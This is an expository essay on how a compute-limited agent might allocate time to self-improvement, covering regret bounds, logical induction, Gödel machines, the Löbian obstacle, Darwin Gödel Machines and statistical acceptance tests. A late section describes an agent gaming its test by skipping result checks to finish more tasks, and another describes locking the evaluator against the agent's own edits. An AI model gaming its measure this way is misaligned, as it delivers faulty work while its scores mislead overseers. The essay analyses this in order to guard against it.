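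A more serious difficulty is that early choices change what later choices are worth. Ordinary regret holds fixed the situations the agent actually faced and measures how much more another choice would have earned in each. Suppose the 100-hour search is certain to succeed, but the agent works for all 1,000 hours. In each hour, working completed a task, while a single hour of searching would have completed none. The agent therefore has no ordinary regret, although it could have completed 800 more tasks by searching first.

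*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed *policy regret*, which compares the agent's result with what it would have achieved by following another policy from the start. By this measure, the agent that never searched has a regret of 800.

Policy regret is much harder to limit than ordinary regret. If the effects of a choice disappear after a known number of rounds, the agent can keep each method for longer than that and compare whole blocks of rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that the agent can then make its average policy regret approach zero, though more slowly than it could with ordinary regret. But a block long enough to test a 100-hour search would last several hundred hours, so an agent with 1,000 hours could complete only two or three blocks. The effects of a good improvement may also never disappear, and Arora, Dekel and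 Tewari proved that if effects can last indefinitely, no rule can guarantee that average policy regret will shrink to zero.

Because some mistakes are permanent, a guarantee has to rest on the assumption that the agent can either recover from its mistakes or recognize the dangerous ones without making them. Suppose one of two redesigns will double the agent's speed and the other will leave it unable to do anything, and nothing shows in advance which is which. Whatever odds the agent uses, there is a possible world in which it has at least a 50% chance of picking the ruinous one, and no later learning can make up for that choice.

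### Beliefs that no fast trader can exploit

The guarantees so far apply to choosing among methods. A theory called logical induction offers a guarantee for beliefs, including beliefs about what a computation will produce. If the 100-hour search is a fixed computation, a belief about whether it will succeed is one of these. The agent could find out by thinking for long enough, but it needs an estimate of p before then.

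*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares an agent's probabilities to prices in a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so an agent that gives a claim a probability of 30 percent will buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents. A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell each day. It *exploits* the agent's prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of reasonably fast) can exploit its prices.

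Many signs of good reasoning follow from this one condition. If the price of a claim kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying at 40 and selling at 60, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. If 3 in 10 claims of some kind are true and no quick program can tell which, a trader could profit from prices that stayed far from 30 cents, so the prices must approach that figure. A logical inductor can therefore learn how often searches of a certain kind succeed, in many cases before it could run the searches.

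Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to build one. They list all the fast traders and give each a budget, so that it stops before it can lose more than a fixed amount. They then combine the traders into a single firm, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the claims turn out, so the firm can never gain more than $1 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader on the list can.

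The theory also bears on the regress problem, because the claims can be about the agent's own beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that logical inductors come to place strong trust in their own reasoning without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

But the algorithm finds its prices by trying possible sets until one works, which makes it too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They also point out that it isn't a method for making decisions and doesn't "think about what to think about".

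A faster version would leave another problem. An agent might want to know how long it must think before its probability for a provable claim rises above 99 percent and stays there. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate such a waiting time for every claim and every level of confidence. If one could, the agent could use it to determine whether any given claim was provable. It would look for a proof while checking whether its probability was still too low after the waiting time. One of the two searches would always succeed, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a claim it can't prove. But no program can decide provability for every claim in a sufficiently rich system, so none can calculate all the waiting times.

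*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task. The criterion also allows any behavior for a limited time. A logical inductor whose first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense would still be a logical inductor, so an agent with 1,000 hours could satisfy the criterion without ever having a sensible belief.

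### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach from beliefs to decisions. An agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward from 0 to 1, and then sees the actual reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for choosing it.

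The agent has *bounded inductive rationality* if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total the hypothesis predicted.

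Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.6 is always right. The agent can therefore reject it only a limited number of times, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, its average reward must also be at least 0.6. If it can't predict the digits, it can achieve this only by almost always taking the first option.

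This standard doesn't depend on what an untried option would have yielded, so it avoids one of the difficulties with regret. Oesterheld and colleagues also think that minimizing regret can be the wrong aim. They describe a case in which an option's reward depends on how likely the agent is to choose it. If the agent is certain to choose A, then A yields 0.75 and B would have yielded 1. If it is certain to choose B, both yield 0.25. An agent that always chooses A has a regret of 0.25 each time. One that always chooses B has no regret but gets only a third of the reward.

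Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet the standard by constructing one that holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that overpromises loses wealth until it can no longer bid high. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so it eventually gets another chance.

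The size of that allowance determines how much testing the agent does, and the theory leaves the size almost entirely open. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis always promises and delivers 0.5, the tenth would deliver 0.9, and no other hypothesis promises as much as 0.5. The tenth can't win until it has accumulated more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. If the allowance were 1/(√n × i²) instead, it would take about 660 rounds.

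The larger allowance permits more overestimation. After 1,000 rounds, the agent's estimates could exceed its rewards by a total of about 100, compared with about 12 under the smaller allowance. Both agents meet the standard, because their average overestimation approaches zero and they eventually test every hypothesis that promises more. So the theory requires the agent to keep exploring but doesn't determine how much, which an agent dividing its hours needs to know.

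The agent also needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues used this argument to prove that no agent can meet the standard for all hypotheses that run as fast as the agent does.

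Their agent is also short-sighted, because it tries to earn the most from the current decision regardless of how it affects later ones. An hour spent on self-improvement earns nothing in that hour, so the agent would learn to avoid it. It could instead treat a whole 1,000-hour plan as a single decision, but then it would need a long series of such plans to learn from.

Oesterheld and colleagues require an agent to learn to decide well in the limit. They don't offer a theory of the best way to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem, and they write that "such a theory cannot exist", though they don't present this as a theorem. Their claim is compatible with Russell and Subramanian's observation that a finite machine always has a best program, but an agent can't count on a general theory to identify that program.

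### Replies to nostalgebraist

Two researchers who work on such theories replied to nostalgebraist's post in 2019. One of them, Abram Demski, who coauthored the paper on bounded inductive rationality, was the reader who divided the boundary into floors and ceilings. He expected the obstacles to improving floors to resemble logical paradoxes, and those to improving ceilings to come from the difficulty of computation. He suggested that logical induction was a kind of highest possible ceiling, because it already takes into account every fast way of judging which heuristics are useful. In a sense, the agent knows it is doing the best it can and doesn't need another level. But he conceded that logical induction is far too slow for a real agent, and that a logical inductor is the agent that gets eaten in the parable.

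Demski's other, more practical example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It uses neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions quickly, and a slower search to examine the possibilities. The search results correct the networks frequently and with little computation, and the corrected networks make later searches better. An agent can improve its quick habits this way without analyzing each use of them. Someone still has to decide how much time to give to searching and how much to training.

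Vanessa Kosoy proposed an agent made of a fixed core that learns from experience and a computer on which the core can run programs. The core treats the computer as part of its environment, so it can learn which programs are worth running, given the resources they use, the same way it learns which actions are worth taking. Because the core never changes, it corresponds to nostalgebraist's boundary.

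Kosoy thought that a proven limit on the core's regret should justify the core. Regret would be measured relative to a collection of incomplete models, each describing a pattern in part of the world. The agent would learn whatever patterns it has room for and use them to its advantage, starting with those simple enough for the core and using the computer to learn more complicated ones.

This reply answers the worry about the boundary more directly than the others. The agent would rely on an untested procedure, but a proof made beforehand would cover it, so the agent wouldn't need a further procedure to test it. But Kosoy offered this as an outline, and the difficulties with policy regret apply to it, since an agent that learns by running programs may run one that does permanent damage. Her *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound for environments with such traps by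 letting the agent sometimes hand a decision to an adviser who knows how to avoid them. Her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds for an agent with incomplete models that chooses repeatedly among simple options. That result leaves out the resources the agent uses to think, so it doesn't yet cover the agent she described in 2019.

nostalgebraist's answer to Demski was that a theory of good ceilings has to treat speed as part of the problem from the start. Researchers often describe an ideal first and look for a practical approximation later. For decisions that an agent must make quickly, nostalgebraist considered a working but impractically slow version of the theory a contradiction in terms.

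Some of the rules in this section pass that test, because an agent can count its wasted hours or update ten weights in far less time than a task takes. A single proof also covers every use of a rule, so the agent doesn't build up the backlog of unjustified decisions that worried nostalgebraist. But these rules apply only when the agent already knows how many hours an improvement will take or which methods it is choosing among. Levin's search and logical induction cover far more possibilities, including methods nobody has thought of, but an agent with 1,000 hours couldn't run either for long enough to benefit.

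## Deciding whether to keep a change to oneself

An agent that has found a possible improvement to itself can try to prove beforehand that the change will help, or it can make the change, watch the results and undo it if they are poor. Requiring a proof protects the agent from harmful changes it couldn't undo, but it may never find a proof. Testing works for almost any reversible change, but it takes time, and a useless change can look good by luck.

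### Rewriting only on a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

A *Gödel machine* starts with one program that does its ordinary work, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also define a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

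u(switch now) > u(keep running the current program).

When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The current program includes the proof searcher, so continuing to run it also means continuing to look for something better. Suppose the agent with 1,000 hours has searched for 100 of them and found a rewrite that cuts each task to 48 minutes and ends the search. Switching now would yield 1,125 tasks, compared with 900 by the old method. But suppose another 50 hours of searching would have an even chance of finding a method that cuts each task to 30 minutes. If the agent continues, and uses the 48-minute method if the search fails, it can expect about 1,381 tasks. The inequality is false, so a Gödel machine would keep searching.

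Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem also covers higher levels of self-improvement, because a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must account for every later rewrite it leads to. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate justification for each level.

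But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A machine that finds no proof in 1,000 hours achieves only what its starting program can do in the time not spent searching, and the designer decides how much time that is. Schmidhuber mentions that one of the simplest possible rewrites would change how the machine divides its time between ordinary work and proof search. A proof could therefore settle nostalgebraist's question for a particular Gödel machine, but until the machine finds that proof, it follows a division that nobody has tested. The starting proof searcher is also a form of Levin's search, with the same enormous constant factor.

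In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends 10 of them building faster hardware, because it has proved that this will raise its expected reward. The running example has the same proportions, and its agent would have to prove that p, the chance that its search succeeds, is above 1/9. It could prove this only if its axioms already contained enough information about searches. Schmidhuber stresses that the machine can reason about probabilities, but an axiom that puts p at 0.3 is still a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, a valid proof can lead the machine to a bad decision, even if its axioms are consistent.

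Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, but replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This seems hasty, since people often adopt a method because it did better in a trial. A Gödel machine can add its observations, including trial results, to its axioms, but it can use those results only if other axioms already specify what a trial implies about later tasks.

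### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proof is hardest to find when an agent wants to replace the part of itself that approves later changes. Suppose agent A takes only actions that it has proved safe in a formal system T. It wants to build a faster successor, B, that follows the same rule. A can't predict everything B will do, because B is meant to find things that A would take too long to find. But A knows that B will take only actions that are provably safe in T. If A could also prove that everything provable in T is true, it could conclude that B's actions will be safe.

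The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why A can't prove this. A consistent system such as T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it can already prove. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So A can approve B in this way only if it first proves that each of B's possible actions is safe, in which case it has little need for B.

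Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. They were studying *tiling agents*, which can approve successors built on the same principles as themselves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* presents the broader question as how an agent can trust that its successors, and their successors, will keep goals similar to its own.

The obstacle suggests that a Gödel machine will struggle to find proofs for major changes to its proof searcher. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which applies only once the machine has found a proof. Smaller changes may be easier to justify. Schmidhuber points out that a machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worthwhile, because it has to show only which option is better, not how good either one is.

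The simplest repair is for A to use a stronger system than B. If A's axioms include "whatever T proves is true", A can approve a successor B that uses T. But B can't approve a successor that also uses T, so B's successor must use a weaker system. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can approve a chain of only ten successors.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a technique called parametric polymorphism, which avoids this countdown. Roughly, each agent proves that its successor will be safe for κ steps, where κ is an unspecified finite number, and the successor proves the same about its own successor for κ − 1 steps. All the agents can then use the same system, but each proves only that nothing goes wrong for some unspecified length of time.

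Other repairs replace certainty with probability. Logical inductors, for example, come to trust their own reasoning, but they are far too slow to use. A more recent tiling result assumes that an agent knows its future choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* finds that if this knowledge is slightly wrong, the error carries over into the conclusion without growing. If the error is worth at most 5 tasks, an unnecessary self-modification can look up to 5 tasks better than making no change. The problem would disappear only if the error shrank to zero as the agent learned, which is not guaranteed.

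An agent can also avoid the obstacle by never replacing the part that approves changes. It can improve everything else, but that part stays in nostalgebraist's boundary. Most of the working systems described below do this.

### Keeping a change while it pays

An agent that can undo its changes has less need for proof. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a rule from Schmidhuber's earlier work for deciding which changes to undo. Under this rule, the *success-story algorithm*, an agent keeps a change only while it has earned reward faster since the change than before.

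Suppose an agent has earned 20 units of reward when it changes itself at hour 60, and a total of 50 by hour 100. It has earned 30 units in the 40 hours since the change, or 0.75 an hour, compared with 0.5 an hour over all 100 hours. It therefore keeps the change.

If the agent has made several changes, it checks the latest one first. Suppose it also changed itself at hour 80, when its total was 38. It has earned 0.6 an hour since then but 0.75 an hour since hour 60, so it undoes the later change. It then checks the earlier one and keeps it. After every check, the surviving changes, made at times t₁, t₂ and so on, satisfy

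R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

where R(t) is the total reward by time t.

*Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes an agent that stays ready to undo any earlier change throughout its life. If the agent in the example earns only 10 more by hour 200, its rate since hour 60 falls to about 0.29 an hour, slightly below its lifetime rate of 0.30, and the agent undoes the change at its next check.

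The rule makes "it seems to work" precise and corrects two common mistakes. It counts time spent learning and testing as time without reward, so an agent can't make a change look good by leaving that time out. It also credits a change with whatever later changes earn. An agent that gets better at improving may see no benefit until it has made several further improvements, and its reward rate since the first change will include them all.

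Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the rule on a program that had to find up to seven goals in a maze. The program used a version of Levin's search that favored instructions from its earlier solutions. With the best settings for each condition, it needed 1.82 million steps without the rule and 0.87 million with it. The rule also left 63 adjustments in force at the end instead of 996. After finding the fifth goal, the program was too specialized in that goal's solution, and the rule undid enough of this to make the sixth easier to find.

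In another experiment, a program learned five increasingly complicated functions and could modify how it modified itself. It soon began to modify itself much more often, then slowed down near the end of its run, when it had little left to learn. It made about 500,000 modifications, of which about 200 were still in effect at the end.

The rule can also lead an agent to discard a good improvement. Suppose the agent in the running example works for 100 hours, searches for 100, and finds a method that doubles its speed. By hour 250, it has completed 100 tasks in the 150 hours since the search began, or 0.67 an hour, compared with 0.8 an hour over its whole life. A check then would make it give up the new method, while a check after hour 300 would make it keep the method. But the hours spent searching are gone either way, so giving up the method at hour 250 would halve the agent's speed without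 recovering them.

The problem is that the rule uses one number to judge both the decision to search and the decision to keep the result. If the agent measured from hour 200, the method would pass every check, but the agent would never count the time spent searching. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say in advance when an agent should run its checks, and they let the agent learn this too.

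The rule also can't separate improvement from luck. If the tasks become easier at hour 60, a useless change made then will survive. If reward depends on chance alone, a useless change has roughly an even chance of passing its first check. Schmidhuber and colleagues write that an algorithm hasn't learned to learn if it improves "merely by luck", but the agent has only one life and can't see how it would have gone without the change. The rule keeps surviving changes on the assumption that they will remain useful, until the record shows otherwise.

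So the success-story algorithm improves on an informal appeal to success but doesn't replace it. An agent can follow the rule at any moment using only what it knows then, and there are many changes the rule doesn't let it keep. But the rule gives no reason to expect the record of success to continue, and it doesn't determine which changes to try.

### Keeping several versions at once

A program can often copy itself easily, so it can keep its old version alongside the new one. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) uses this to improve coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing software. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks some of them to modify their own code. It then tests the new versions and adds promising ones to the archive. An agent with a mediocre score can stay, because one of its descendants may do well.

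*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the process began with a single agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had tools only for running commands and editing files. The agents can rewrite their tools and instructions, but *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the language model stays the same and that test scores replace the proofs Schmidhuber required.

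In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between how well a coding agent codes and how well it improves itself, even though changing its code is itself a coding task. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will become, so they judged each agent by its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its three descendants pass 24, 25 and 26. Agent B passes 25, but its descendants pass 31, 33 and 35. A system that compares the two agents' own scores before they have descendants will rank A higher. When descendants are included, A's success rate is 52.5 percent and B's is 62 percent, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to continue with B.

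For each clade, it randomly draws a success rate from the range that fits the clade's record, with likelier rates coming up more often, and it expands the clade with the highest draw. It doesn't always choose the clade with the best record, because a clade with few tests might be better than it looks. For example, a clade with 3 passes in 5 tests could easily have a true rate of 40 or 75 percent, so it sometimes gets a higher draw than one with 124 passes in 200.

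*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also reports a theorem from this work. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could do what a Gödel machine does. But a clade's value depends on descendants that don't exist yet. When an agent has just changed itself, the only evidence about its clade is its own score, which Wang and colleagues found unreliable. The system can get better evidence only by using resources to create and test more descendants. An agent that judges an S-shaped curve by its first hour has a similar difficulty, because the early results are weak evidence of the later ones.

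The clade measure extends an idea from the success-story algorithm, which also gives a change credit for the results of the changes that follow it. An archive also makes it possible to compare lines of descent that started from different changes, which a single agent with one life can't do.

Later systems differ in how much they leave fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change how the system maintains the archive or chooses parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the original system also used a fixed, handwritten procedure to generate instructions about what to improve. Its own version lets agents rewrite their procedure for proposing improvements and extends the approach beyond coding. Another successor, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), continues the work on coding agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that modifies its own tools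 while fixing software, rather than in a separate improvement phase. Dream-RSI, by contrast, leaves the coding agent unchanged and uses simulations of past discoveries to improve how it explores.

### How useless changes pass a test

Suppose an agent tests 200 changes to itself, none of which has any effect. It adopts a change if results at least as good as those it sees would occur by chance no more than 5 percent of the time. It will adopt about 10 of them, and by the time it has tested 14, it is more likely than not to have adopted at least one.

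If useful changes are rare, most of the changes the agent adopts may be useless, even though each one passed a test. Suppose it also tests 10 changes that really help, and each has an 80 percent chance of passing. The agent will then adopt about 18 changes, 10 of which do nothing.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works during the day, edits its own neural network at night, and runs 256 tasks to confirm each night's edit. In one case, the agent found that its replies often exceeded the length limit when they began by restating what "the user" wanted. The cut-off text then entered its next prompt and caused more long replies. After a small edit made such openings rarer, the agent produced about 8 percent less text per episode.

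An agent can confirm a large improvement by running 256 tasks, but not a small one. If it succeeds about half the time, chance typically moves its score by about 3 percentage points. If it tried 20 useless edits and kept the one with the highest score, that score would on average be about 6 points too high. The agent would have to test that edit again on new tasks to discover the error.

Slightly harmful changes can pass too, and their effects add up. In 2021 the statistician Jean Feng and colleagues studied a version of this problem in medical software, where a regulator may approve an update if it isn't much worse than the previous version. If each update can be 1 percent worse, the software can lose 18 percent of its performance over 20 updates that all meet the standard. Comparing each update with the original as well would reveal the decline.

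### An error budget

An agent can limit false acceptances by deciding at the start how much risk of error it will accept over its whole life, then spending a little of that amount on each test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use such a budget in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. If the total risk is 5 percent, the agent can allow test number k an error rate of

0.05/[k(k + 1)].

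This gives 2.5 percent for the first test, about 0.8 percent for the second and 0.4 percent for the third. These rates never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests the agent runs. So if each test is valid, the agent has at most a 5 percent chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. Among 200 useless changes, it would adopt fewer than 0.05 on average, compared with 10 before.

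The agent can screen candidate changes however it likes, but for a test to be valid, it must then fix the candidate, the measure and the allowed error rate before collecting new evidence. Failed tests also use up part of the budget. If all these conditions hold and the measure never changes, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every change the agent adopts makes it better by that measure.

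A stricter test needs more evidence. Suppose scores on a task range from 0 to 1, and a change raises an agent's average score by 0.1. With one of the tests in the paper, about 1,800 comparisons give the agent an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement at an error rate of 5 percent. At the stricter error rate allowed for test number 200, the same chance takes about 4,900. If the improvement is only 0.01, both numbers are a hundred times larger. Each comparison would take the agent in the running example two hours, because it has to do a one-hour task by both methods, so it couldn't finish even 1,800 in its 1,000 hours. It could detect a gain of 0.5 much sooner, since 72 comparisons would be enough.

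Wu and colleagues tried different rules on a program that estimates integrals. At each of 40 steps, the program could change how finely it divided the problem. The results below are averages over 2,000 runs.

| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
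| Screening, then an error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirming each change with a second test prevented the errors here, and the budget used more resources without any further benefit. When the program had to meet a stricter standard of accuracy, even short screening produced no errors, so the extra comparisons were unnecessary.

In simulations with noisier results, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from almost 4 percent to about 0.2 percent. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it also made the agent reject many good changes. When no available change raised the score by more than 0.1, the agent ended up worse off with the budget because it accepted only 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 under the ordinary 5 percent test.

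The error budget limits how often an agent is wrong but not how much it loses, so the agent should consider how much it would lose from each kind of mistake before it sets an error rate. Suppose it has 900 hours left, each task takes an hour, and a new method has a 30 percent chance of halving that time and otherwise makes no difference. If switching takes no time, the agent should switch immediately, because it can expect to complete 270 more tasks, even though no test would certify the change on such weak evidence. If the method might instead destroy the agent's ability to work, even a 5 percent risk could be far too high.

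A strict test can take much less time than the search that comes before it. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and then tried several ways of training it further. The training took about four hours, and the two confirmation tests took about half a minute each. The first candidate improved accuracy by 12 percentage points and passed. The second had seemed 0.4 points better during development, but on 25,000 new draws from the test images, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the current version was right 405 times, so the agent kept the current version. This single run, with two decisions, shows that the procedure works but not how often it errs.

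An agent that keeps to a fixed budget may eventually stop changing. Wu and colleagues proved that if the amount of evidence each test can provide is limited in a certain way, the agent will almost surely adopt only finitely many changes, even if useful ones keep appearing. It could start a new budget, but it would lose the original guarantee. The budget can therefore make the agent stop whether or not more improvement would be worthwhile.

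### Tests that reward the wrong thing

All these methods judge a change by a measure somebody has chosen. Suppose half of each one-hour task consists of checking the result, and the agent finds a change that skips the checking, so it finishes twice as many tasks. If the test counts only finished tasks, the change will pass at any error rate, and more evidence will make the agent more confident in a bad decision. The success-story algorithm will keep the change because reward comes faster. A Gödel machine could prove the change worthwhile if its utility function also counted only finished tasks. Wu and colleagues say that an error budget can't repair a badly chosen objective.

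The mismatch that Wang and colleagues found is a less obvious case. Coding tests measure how well an agent writes software, which matters for direct work. A system that uses the same score to choose which agent should produce the next generation is using it to predict how good that agent's successors will be, which the tests don't measure.

An agent can sometimes detect a bad measure by comparing it with a slower but better one on a few cases. If skipping the checks leaves mistakes in a tenth of the finished tasks, carefully examining 20 of them has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. This takes perhaps 10 hours, which is a small loss compared with hundreds of faulty tasks. But the agent has to suspect that some finished tasks might be wrong, and be able to recognize a correct one.

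A rule for keeping changes also has to specify who may change the test. In the statistical Gödel machine, the agent cannot rewrite the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to these, because passing the old test is no evidence that a new test is valid. In July 2026, Biswa Sengupta built the same kind of budget into a broader design for agents, but did not prove that the whole design remains safe when the agent's own changes alter the situations it meets. Protecting the test prevents an agent from relaxing the standard to approve a change that has already failed, but it also means that someone outside the agent has to correct the test when it is wrong.

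## What a good result shows about the decision behind it

An acceptance test evaluates a single change, but someone auditing an allocation policy needs to know whether the agent was right to spend the hours that produced the change. An agent that got lucky when p was 0.05 still made a bad bet, even if its new method passes every fair test. People find it hard to judge the bet separately from the result, even when they agree that they should.

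### Judging decisions by how they turn out

In 1988, Baron and Hershey tested whether people rate the same decision differently after a good result and a bad one. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case was a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. Each student read two versions of the case, placed far apart in the list. On average, the students rated the decision to operate 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

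Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to affect the ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had also rated the successful decisions higher.

Some students may have suspected that a physician knew more than the description included. The third experiment therefore used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300, and 40 people rated his choice from −30 to 30. If he gambled, his choice averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, it averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So people also marked his decision down because he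 had passed up a win.

In the last experiment, results led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. A class of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a mystery deck. In two versions, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. So the classmate who lost had made the better decision. When the classmate had won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

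*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, using a plan registered in advance. Each person read only one version, either the success or the failure. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This effect is larger than in 1988, but the different design makes the sizes hard to compare. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so it isn't clear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

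Only 44 people in the replication said that results shouldn't affect the rating, a difference from the original that matters for calling this a bias. Those 44 still favored successes, with average ratings of 1.71 for successes and 0.96 for failures. Most of the others thought that results should count, so they weren't violating a standard they accepted. But participants said whether results should count after rating the decision, and some may have been defending the rating they had just given.

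### When a result is fair evidence

An observer who can't see an agent's reasoning can reasonably count a successful search in the decision's favor, because success suggests that the agent had good grounds to expect it. Baron and Hershey accept this, which is why they told their subjects everything the decision-maker knew. Once the observer has read in the agent's notes that it put p at 0.05, the success is no reason to think better of the decision.

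Hershey and Baron later argued in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) that other studies had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary version is the fallacy of reasoning that because good decisions lead to good results, a good result must come from a good decision. But the probabilistic version can be sound. If good decisions succeed more often than bad ones, a success makes it more likely that the decision was good, and the auditor has to work out by how much.

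A result can also improve the agent's later estimates, but Baron and Hershey point out that this works only across a series of similar decisions. For example, someone can learn about a deck whose contents are unknown by drawing cards from it, but learns nothing from drawing from an ordinary deck and putting the card back each time.

### How slowly a record builds up

Suppose 100-hour searches succeed 30 percent of the time under a careful policy for choosing them and 10 percent of the time under a careless one. In the running example, an agent that runs one search can expect to complete 1,170 tasks under the careful policy. Under the careless policy, it can expect to complete 990, slightly fewer than if it never searched.

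An observer who starts out thinking that the two policies are equally likely can update the odds after each search. A success is three times as likely under the careful policy, so it multiplies the odds in favor of "careful" by 3. A failure has a 70 percent chance under the careful policy and a 90 percent chance under the careless one, so it multiplies the odds by 7/9, or about 0.78. After s successes and f failures, the odds are

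3^s × (7/9)^f to 1.

One success gives odds of 3 to 1. Ten searches with three successes, an average record for the careful policy, give only about 4.6 to 1.

Suppose the observer wants odds of 20 to 1 before accepting the record as proof. This is a sensible safeguard, since a careless policy has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching those odds by luck. If the policy is careful, each search raises the logarithm of the odds by an average of

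0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154.

The logarithm has to rise by ln 20, or about 3, so this takes about 20 searches. (The exact average is nearer 22, because the last success usually raises the odds above the target.) At 100 hours each, 20 searches take 2,000 hours, twice the agent's budget. Even if the agent spent all its 1,000 hours on ten searches and completed no tasks, it would have only about a 28 percent chance of reaching 20 to 1.

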